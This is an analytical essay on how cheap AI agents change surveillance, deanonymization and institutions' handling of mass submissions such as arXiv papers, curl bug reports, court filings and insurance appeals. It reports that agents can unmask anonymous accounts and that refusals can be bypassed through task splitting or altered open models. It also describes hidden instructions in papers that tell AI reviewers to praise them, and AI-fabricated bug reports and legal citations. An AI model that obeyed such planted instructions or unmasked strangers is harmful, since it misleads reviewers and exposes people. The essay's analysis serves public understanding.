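Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, argued that the law should step in when technology removes a protection of this kind. They started from *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 case in which police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". He gave no figures, so Bankston and Soltani estimated what it cost to track one person for 28 days:

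| Method | Total | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars following in secret | $184,800 | $275 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $70,760 | $105 |
| GPS tracker | $240 | $0.36 |
| Location data from the phone company | $30 to $2,800 | $0.04 to $4.17 |

"Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance" proposes that a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth or less of what the same surveillance cost before. Police would then normally need a warrant to use it. Tracking a suspect with a beeper costs more than a third as much as following them with five cars, so the rule would not require a warrant. GPS tracking costs about a 300th as much as using a beeper, so police would normally need one. These results fit the Supreme Court's earlier decisions about beepers and GPS.

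Bankston and Soltani admit that the tenfold line is somewhat arbitrary. It would also miss gradual change if courts compared each technique only with the one before it. Three successive techniques could each cost a fifth as much as the last, reducing the cost to a 125th of the original without crossing the line.

Their figures leave out the cost of reviewing the data, which matters more now than in 2014 because agents can do the review cheaply. Police could already track far more people than their detectives had time to think about, since someone had to look through a month of locations to work out that the stop every Tuesday was a clinic.

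### Putting names to anonymous accounts

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurements of what agents can find out about strangers. The researchers took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities they knew because the users had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, gave an agent a summary of what each person's posts revealed, and let it search the web for that person.

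The agent named the right person in 226 of 338 cases, named the wrong person in 25, and gave no name in the rest. Its recall, the share of people it correctly identified, was 67%. Its precision, the share of its answers that were right, was 90% (226 of 251). A searcher can usually trade one for the other, because an agent that answers only when very confident will name fewer people but make fewer mistakes.

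Each search cost $1 to $4, or $1.50 to $6 per correct name. Lermen and colleagues think a human investigator could need hours for the same job. At $50 an hour, four hours of work would cost $200. They argue that the agent changes the cost of identifying someone more than the ability to do it, because it relies on clues that a skilled investigator would also notice, such as a city, an old employer or an unusual hobby. Someone who would pay $20 to learn who runs an account would never have hired an investigator but might well use the agent, so identifying an ordinary stranger is now viable.

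Real anonymous accounts are harder to identify than these were, because people who link to their LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide and probably mention their work and home town more freely than people who are. Even among people who had once posted their LinkedIn address, the agent identified only 9 of 36 Reddit users who had asked for career advice, probably because many of their posts were about software engineering in general.

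The researchers expect the agent to make no more wrong guesses about real anonymous accounts than about their test accounts. Its precision, the share of its guesses that are right, could still fall because it would make fewer right guesses. If the agent had correctly named only 45 of the 338 people and still got 25 wrong, its precision would have been 64% instead of 90%.

The most realistic test used interviews with scientists who had been promised some privacy. Anthropic had removed identifying details before publishing the interviews. The agent searched for 33 of the scientists, identified 9 and gave wrong answers for 2 others. The researchers had to judge these matches themselves, so the count is uncertain.

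The risk grows with how much a person writes. In another test, the researchers split each of 9,781 Reddit users' posts about films into two artificial accounts and had models match them up again. At 90% precision, the models matched 3% of the users who had mentioned only one film in both accounts, and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A larger pool of candidates reduced the risk only modestly. When the researchers matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts at the same precision, they found 68% of the true matches among 1,000 accounts and 55% among 89,000.

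### Forty wrong names

In most of these tests, the person the agent was looking for was always there to be found. A real searcher often doesn't know that. Suppose 1,000 anonymous accounts have criticised a company, and the company searches its staff records for the people behind them. If the author is an employee, its software names the right person 60% of the time. In 4% of all searches it names an innocent employee, whether or not the author works there. If *p* is the share of authors who are employees, then

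precision = 0.6*p* / (0.6*p* + 0.04)

| Authors who are employees | Correct names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 40 | 94% |
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 6 | 40 | 13% |

The software is equally good in all three rows. A vendor that tested it only on employees' accounts could honestly advertise 94% precision. But most of a company's critics are probably customers. If only ten are employees, the company gets the names of 46 people, 40 of whom did nothing.

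A cautious searcher can avoid many of these mistakes by accepting only the most confident matches. Lermen and colleagues calculate that their method could keep 90% precision and still find about 9% of the people who can be found, even if only one search in 10,000 has a correct answer. Their data can't really support this estimate. To keep 90% precision under those conditions, the method would have to name the wrong person no more than about once in a million searches, but they ran only 5,000 searches for people who weren't there. Even if none of those produced a wrong name, the true error rate could be as high as 3 in 5,000, and at that rate more than 98% of the names would be wrong.

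These mistakes cost the company little, but the 40 employees could lose their jobs.

Police already act on automated matches. Flock Safety, an American company, scans 20 billion vehicles a month and alerts police officers within seconds, according to The Flaw's *Surveillance Technologies*. A man named Upchurch received a $35,000 settlement from the officer who arrested him in a case involving Flock's system. If one scan in a million produced a false alert, police would receive 20,000 false alerts a month.

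### Reading everyone's messages

Governments have been able to collect far more messages than they could pay people to read. Suppose a government obtains everything 10 million people write, and each person writes 1,000 words a day. It would need about 83,000 full-time readers, each reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day. OpenAI's cheapest model, priced at 20 cents per million input tokens, could process all of it for about $2,700 a day, or 10 cents per person per year. OpenAI could refuse such a customer, but the government could run a downloadable model on its own computers.

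Human readers protect privacy because they are expensive, but also because some of the 83,000 would refuse the work or talk to a journalist, which software won't reliably do. At this scale, a system that wrongly flagged one person in 1,000 would also put 10,000 innocent people under suspicion.

Governments can learn a lot about people by buying data instead of intercepting it. *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a court filing by the civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT, describes how American agencies buy sensitive data from commercial brokers. The groups argue that no statute stops agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to get. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company, but the groups say intelligence agencies interpret such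 protections narrowly.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

This gap in the law became part of a public dispute in 2026. The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. In January it asked to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", as Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

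In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can combine these scattered, harmless facts into a full picture of anyone's life. The Supreme Court drew much the same distinction between scattered records and a single file in 1989.

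The Department replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, and that a technology company shouldn't decide what the military may do. The two sides may have meant different things by mass surveillance. If the Department doesn't count combining data it has bought as mass surveillance, its assurance wouldn't cover the case that worried Amodei. This isn't evidence that the Department was planning such a programme.

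In March the Department declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", cancelled its contracts and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. An April order from a federal appeals court, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026), confirms that the Department did this because Anthropic had refused the two uses. Anthropic sued in two courts under different laws. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that a judge in California found over the summer that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. In September the appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon, finding that it had reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop the model from doing national security work.

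On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

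The lawsuits are about how the government may treat a supplier, so they won't settle whether it may use AI to search data it has bought about Americans. A supplier's refusal is also a weak safeguard, since the Department can buy a model from someone else. And people who welcome Anthropic's refusal might object if a company used the same power to block something they wanted their elected government to do.

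### Employers

Monitoring staff is even cheaper than monitoring a country. A company whose 1,000 employees each write 3,000 words a day in emails and chats would need 25 full-time readers to keep up. Opus 5.5 could read all these messages for $16 a day. Many companies already have them on their own servers.

Amazon and Meta have already tracked how much their employees use AI. A company could also use records of coding sessions, like those Anthropic studied for research, to decide whom to dismiss.

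There is little good evidence on what happens when AI reads everything employees write, but research on older forms of electronic monitoring is discouraging. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2022) combined 94 samples with more than 23,000 people. It found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, and it found that monitoring increased stress. Workers had better attitudes when employers monitored them openly and less invasively. AI monitoring might work better because a model can judge the content of an email instead of counting keystrokes, though that might also make it more stressful.

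False alarms add up when checks are repeated. If an agent wrongly flags 1% of honest employees for misconduct each month, and the mistakes are independent, about 11% of them will face suspicion at least once over a year.

### When searching helps

Cheap investigation also has good uses, and the table of wrong names helps show which ones. Suppose a charity searches hospital and shelter records for 1,000 missing people, only ten of whom are in the records. The search returns 46 possible matches, of which six are right. Someone makes 46 phone calls and finds six missing people, spending a few minutes on each of the 40 wrong matches. A precision of 13% is far too low for accusing employees of disloyalty, but it works well here because a person checks each match before anyone acts on it, and a wrong match harms almost nobody.

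Fraud detection could save public money or harm honest people, depending on what the government does with the results. If 46 benefit claims look suspicious and six are fraudulent, having investigators check them all may pay for itself, but having a computer stop all 46 payments would leave 40 honest families without their income. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, used a crude formula to estimate welfare overpayments and left people to prove that they didn't owe the money. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. Robodebt didn't use AI, and better software would have made fewer mistakes, but the people it wrongly billed would still have needed someone to hear their side.

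Journalists have perhaps the strongest claim to cheap searches. The reporters in the 1989 case were investigating organised crime and political corruption, and practical obscurity protected Charles Medico from them. The FBI released his brothers' files only after the brothers had died, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which brought the case. An agent could compare thousands of government contracts with lists of political donors, which few newspapers could pay a reporter to do. Such searches concern how officials use public power, so they are easier to justify than a search for the name behind a stranger's film reviews.

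Supporters of police cameras argue that the cameras deter crime and catch offenders quickly, so fewer people end up in the criminal justice system. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replies that the same argument would justify a government camera pointed at every home. That is a fair objection to the idea that reducing crime is enough to justify cameras, though someone can support cameras on main roads without wanting them pointed at homes.

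### Which limits would work?

A warrant requirement like the one Bankston and Soltani propose would make police justify a search to a judge, however little it costs. That would prevent most speculative searches by police, but it wouldn't bind employers, stalkers or criminals. It would also do little about purchased data unless the law treated the purchase as a search. Congress could require a warrant for purchases too, but agencies would keep whatever they collect in other ways, and private buyers could still buy the data.

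*Search and Seizure Budgets* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2023) proposes limiting how many searches and seizures police may carry out in a given period. A budget would bring back some of the scarcity that human labour used to impose, since police would have to save their searches for cases that matter. It wouldn't stop an officer from using one to look up a former girlfriend. Its effect also depends on what counts as one search. The budget would limit very little if a single query across the 20 billion scans Flock collects in a month counted as one.

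Websites can limit how quickly anyone downloads users' posts, and can block bulk copying. These measures would make it harder to search for thousands of people at once, but they wouldn't protect one person from a patient stalker or protect posts that others have already copied. Lermen and colleagues, for example, took some of their data from archives of Reddit comments that anyone can download.

AI companies can train models to refuse to identify people and watch for customers who try. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about this because the work breaks down into summarising, searching and ranking, each of which looks harmless by itself. Refusals might still deter a casual user who asks outright for the name behind an account, but they don't stop people from using downloadable models that someone has altered to comply.

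Organisations that publish interviews, court records or medical notes could first have an agent try to identify the people in them, and withhold any record it can trace to a person. This check would have identified some of the scientists in Anthropic's interviews. But a later model may identify people that today's models can't, and organisations can't take back a file once others have copied it.

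The EU's AI Act bans employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. It treats other AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers as high-risk, so they will be subject to the Act's human oversight duties once those duties take effect. The duties should help an employee who faces a false accusation, but they don't stop an employer from reading everything. European data protection law sets some limits on that.

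People can also protect themselves by writing less about their lives or using a new account for each subject. The film test suggests this works, since someone who mentions one film is much harder to trace than someone who mentions ten. But a person who asks a forum about a rare disease or a violent husband has to give details to get useful advice, and an agent would search for those details.

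## What happens to institutions when applying or complaining costs almost nothing?

The cost of human time has protected institutions as well as private citizens. Courts, insurers and scientific archives have to read what people send them, and they could mostly keep up because a legal claim, an appeal or a paper took hours or weeks to write. An agent can now write any of these cheaply, but someone still has to judge it. Some of the extra submissions are worthless, and some come from people with a good case who could never afford to make it before.

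### Effort as a filter

People usually complain or apply when

*qb* > *c*

where *q* is the chance of success, *b* is what success is worth to them and *c* is the cost of preparing the complaint. Suppose a complaint to a bank takes six hours at $50 an hour, or $300. Two customers stay silent at that price:

- The bank wrongly charged one of them $300. They have an 80% chance of getting it back, so complaining is worth $240.
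- The other has a baseless claim for $10,000 and a 1% chance of success, so complaining is worth $100.

If an agent can write a complaint for $10, a customer with a baseless claim and a customer with a sound claim for a small sum will both complain. Previously, the time and expense deterred both. That burden was heaviest for people who write slowly, don't know the official language well or can't take time off work.

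Readers could learn something from the effort people put into an application, though. In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Galdin and Silbert studied applications on Freelancer.com, a site where people bid for short jobs. Before language models, employers were willing to pay more for workers who had tailored their application to the job, but afterwards they weren't. In a simulated market where employers could no longer learn anything about ability from written applications, they hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

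Reviewers also have to work harder for each good submission they find. Suppose a journal spends two hours on every paper:

| Submissions | Share that are good | Good papers | Review hours | Hours per good paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20% | 400 | 4,000 | 10 |
| 4,000 | 10% | 400 | 8,000 | 20 |
| 4,000 | 15% | 600 | 8,000 | 13.3 |

If 10% of the papers are good, all the extra ones are bad and the journal gains nothing from its extra 4,000 hours of review. If 15% are good, it gains 200 good papers and spends 20 extra hours for each, which may be worthwhile. But many journals don't have the extra hours. With only 4,000 hours, the journal could review half of the 4,000 papers. If it picked them at random, it would find 300 good ones even at the 15% rate, which is 100 fewer than before, although authors wrote 200 more.

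### Two papers a month

arXiv is a free website where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. Volunteer moderators check that each paper meets basic scholarly standards. According to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv's announcement of its new rules, submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the latest month's papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets. There used to be a practical limit on how fast anyone could write papers, so moderators only had to restrain the few people who far exceeded it. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers a month as a stopgap.

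Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says a relatively small share of authors send a large number of poor papers (quoted in Gault, 2026). Good papers can wait days or weeks as a result. arXiv lets authors use AI if they disclose it, and submission totals don't show how much of the growth is sound research finished sooner.

arXiv submissions rose again after the limit took effect, reaching a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October has one more day than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%, compared with an average of nearly 3% a month over the previous two years. The limit may have slowed the growth, but one month of data is too little to tell.

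The limit is also easy to get around because it applies only to the person who submits a paper. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) therefore expects large collaborations to have different co-authors submit their papers. Five people who write together can still submit ten papers a month, compared with two for someone who works alone.

Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on moderators' time rather than on how much science people do. Rejected papers also count towards the submission limit, so one mistake can use up half of the month's allowance. The limit is hardest on researchers whose automated experiments produce a real result every week, although they could often combine several results in one paper.

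### Faults in curl

curl is a free program for transferring data, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. In 2019 it began paying people who reported security flaws. By 2025, many reports were AI-written accounts of flaws that didn't exist, and the share that curl could confirm had fallen from about 15% to below 5%. The project stopped paying at the end of January 2026, as *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) announced. Not all the AI reports were bad even then. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl, knew of more than a hundred good ones that had led to corrections, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

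The invented reports had practically disappeared by spring, probably more because AI had improved than because the payments had ended. When someone asked why quality had improved in March, Stenberg answered that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". His *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) also lists more than two dozen other projects where people had noticed the same improvement.

The number of reports kept growing after the payments ended. By late May, curl was receiving them at four to five times the 2024 rate, according to Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026). In his weekly email of 24 October 2026, he mentioned about ten new reports a day. Each takes hours or days to assess, according to his talk slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), and better reports take longer because nobody can dismiss them at a glance. At three hours each, ten reports a day would occupy nearly four people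 full time.

Some of this work is very valuable. curl disclosed 24 security flaws with its October release (Stenberg, email of 16 October 2026). One was rated "high" severity, a rating curl had given to only two other flaws since 2021 (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). Criminals with the same tools might otherwise have found these flaws first.

Many other reports are correct but hardly worth anyone's time. In November Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl 45 supposed security flaws in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

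- Five were security flaws, all minor.
- Another 36 were ordinary bugs.
- Three were not bugs at all.
- One was completely wrong, and its suggested repair would have created the flaw it warned about.

Forty-one of the 45 identified a real problem, which is excellent by the standard of the 2025 reports. But Stenberg notes that AI tends to find faults that no user has ever run into. curl can't ignore the minor security flaws either, because if it refuses to list one in the public catalogue of known flaws, the reporter can appeal and someone else will list it.

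curl has tried several ways to cope. It refused all reports in July, except from customers with paid support contracts, according to the copy of the announcement that LinuxBot posted on a Linux forum. The maintainers feared an avalanche in August, but received seven reports in the first week and confirmed one, as Stenberg's email of 8 August 2026 describes. The break gave them a rest, though it clearly didn't solve the problem, given the ten reports a day in October.

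Since 26 October, curl has handled all but the most serious security flaws in public so that outsiders can help. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users get the fix. The project also limits each contributor to two open proposals for code changes at a time, whether or not they use AI.

### People who never had their day in court

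Courts receive both good cases that people couldn't make before and invented material. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court cases in which someone relied on material that an AI had made up, usually nonexistent precedents. It passed 500 cases in late 2025, and people without lawyers accounted for more than half of the American cases. The judge or the opposing lawyer has to search for each precedent before concluding that it doesn't exist, and the opposing party pays for its lawyer's search.

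But many people with good cases have never had any help. In 2022 the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated that low-income Americans got too little help or none with 92% of their serious civil legal problems. The Pew Charitable Trusts found in 2020 that, where data existed, courts had decided more than 70% of debt collection lawsuits by default, usually because the person being sued never responded. Some of those people would have had a good defence, for example that they had already paid or that the debt was someone else's.

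Suppose a court receives 1,000 debt lawsuits and 700 of the people sued don't respond. Agents then help 300 of the 700 write a reply, and 100 of these people turn out to have a good defence. If each reply takes the court half an hour, the 300 replies take 150 hours, or an hour and a half for each person it would otherwise have wrongly ordered to pay. Before, the court saved those 150 hours by deciding the cases after hearing only one side. It would overlook this if it counted only its workload, which grew by 300 filings, two thirds of which failed.

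Debt collectors were already filing standard claims in bulk, so agents help defendants catch up. Collectors can use agents too, and may start suing over debts that used to be too small to pursue. Most courts don't record whether an AI helped with a filing, so it's hard to say which effect is larger.

### Insurance appeals

Health insurance has better figures on what people give up by not appealing. KFF, a health policy organisation, found that insurers in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover many older Americans, refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed only 11.7% of the refusals, but 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

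About 2.8 million refusals therefore went unchallenged. People probably appeal their strongest cases, so the success rate for the rest would be lower than 82%. If it were 30%, another 850,000 appeals would have succeeded. An agent that writes a good appeal letter in a few minutes could help these patients get treatment.

Some insurers could already refuse claims with little effort. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If the report is right, agents would give patients some of the speed insurers already had.

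Easier appeals could also lead insurers to refuse less often. Suppose a wrongful refusal saves an insurer $500 if the patient accepts it. If the patient appeals, the insurer pays for the treatment anyway and spends $100 on the appeal. When 10% of patients appeal, the insurer gains an average of $440 per wrongful refusal. When 90% appeal, it loses $40. An insurer that noticed this would refuse fewer valid requests, and the number of appeals would then fall. arXiv can't reduce the number of papers it receives in this way, because it does nothing to provoke them.

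### Fees and deposits

A limit like arXiv's would be cruel if applied to insurance appeals, because the people with the most refusals to appeal are often the sickest. A fee lets people send as many appeals as they are willing to pay for, but Britain's experience is discouraging. Starting in 2013, employees there had to pay up to £390 to bring an employment tribunal a simple claim, such as one for unpaid wages, and up to £1,200 for claims such as unfair dismissal. The number of claims fell by about two thirds.

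The Supreme Court found in *UNISON v Lord Chancellor* (2017) that a smaller share of claims succeeded after the fees were introduced, which suggests that the fees hadn't mainly deterred weak claims. It struck them down as an unlawful barrier to justice. A fee raises *c* just as hours of writing do, so someone owed £300 in wages won't pay £390 to recover it, however strong their case.

A refundable deposit is better at discouraging bad reports without discouraging good ones. Suppose curl paid $500 for a real flaw and required a $50 deposit, which it returned if the report was good. A reporter with a 90% chance of being right would gain $445 per report on average. Someone who sent in guesses with a 2% chance of being right would lose $39 per report on average, and would soon stop.

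The effect of a deposit depends on which reports qualify for a refund. If Anthropic had paid a deposit on each of its 45 reports to curl, it would have lost 40 deposits under a rule that refunded only confirmed security flaws, but only four under a rule that refunded every report of a real problem. The stricter rule would discourage trivial reports, but it would also discourage honest people who can't tell a bug from a security flaw, a distinction that experts argue about.

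Deposits still shut out anyone who doesn't have the cash. British employment tribunals partly avoid this by requiring them selectively. A judge who thinks an argument has little chance of success can require a deposit of up to £1,000 before the claimant may continue with it, and must take the claimant's means into account. But the judge has to read the case first, so deposits save time on hearings but not on reading.

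### Knowing who sent it

Institutions can also favour people they already trust. The security company Aisle has used AI tools to find 35 published flaws in curl, more than anyone else. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) credits the skilled people who back up the findings. Aisle's employees have also written dozens of changes to curl's code. Given that record, a maintainer with ten new reports would sensibly open Aisle's first.

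Newcomers without connections find it harder to get someone to vouch for them. Since January, arXiv has required first-time submitters to get an endorsement from an established author in their field, where an academic email address used to be enough (Library Learning Space, 2026). Someone at a well-known university can ask a colleague. A self-taught researcher, or one in a country with few arXiv authors, has to persuade a stranger, who may be getting many requests from people with AI-written papers.

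arXiv also made computer science review articles and position papers go through peer review elsewhere first. The AI safety researcher Stephen Casper, quoted by MEXC, objected that young people and those without much computing power write a disproportionate share of them. The rule saves moderators' time partly by passing the work to journals, whose reviewers are also volunteers.

Punishment works only if people can't easily change their identity. The curl project banned people who submitted invented reports, but they could come back under a new account the next day. Scientists can't change names so easily. According to Economist Writing Every Day, since May arXiv has imposed a one-year ban on everyone listed as an author on a paper that contains clear evidence of unchecked AI text, such as invented references or a chatbot's leftover remarks. This gives co-authors a reason to read what they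 sign, but it catches only careless authors, because a dull paper with correct references doesn't break the rule.

### When machines write and machines judge

The obvious answer to AI-written submissions is to have AI read them. Rejecting every report that AI helped write would no longer work for curl. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg writes that all of the hundreds of reports in recent months involved AI, and that ignoring the real flaws among them would endanger users.

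An AI reader therefore has to judge the content, and senders can test different drafts on it. Suppose it wrongly accepts 10% of worthless applications. If its decisions on different drafts were independent, a sender who tried 20 versions would have an 88% chance of getting at least one through, and an agent can write 20 versions for very little money. Other attempts to trick AI readers are more direct. In July 2025, Nikkei found 17 papers on arXiv with hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to praise them.

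A computer that checks a fact is much harder to trick. A program can look up whether a precedent exists before a court clerk opens the file. Bug reports to curl now often include a short program that triggers the fault, and a computer could run it to confirm that something goes wrong. Such a test would have stopped many of the invented reports in 2025. It would have filtered out few of the 36 ordinary bugs in Anthropic's email, because a person had to decide that they put nobody at risk.

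Mistaken rejections matter more when people have a right to what they are asking for. Suppose an AI decides 100,000 benefit appeals and rejects 50,000 of them, 2,000 wrongly. If nobody can ask for a human decision, those 2,000 people lose money they are owed. If asking is free, agents may ask on behalf of nearly all 50,000 people, and officials would again have to decide nearly half of the appeals themselves.

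The benefits office could let the AI approve appeals but not reject them. Officials would still have to read 50,000 cases, but no one would lose a benefit without a person looking at their case. The office would bear the cost of wrong approvals, which it could estimate by checking a random sample of approvals. It would have to keep sampling, because applicants' agents would soon learn which arguments the AI accepts.
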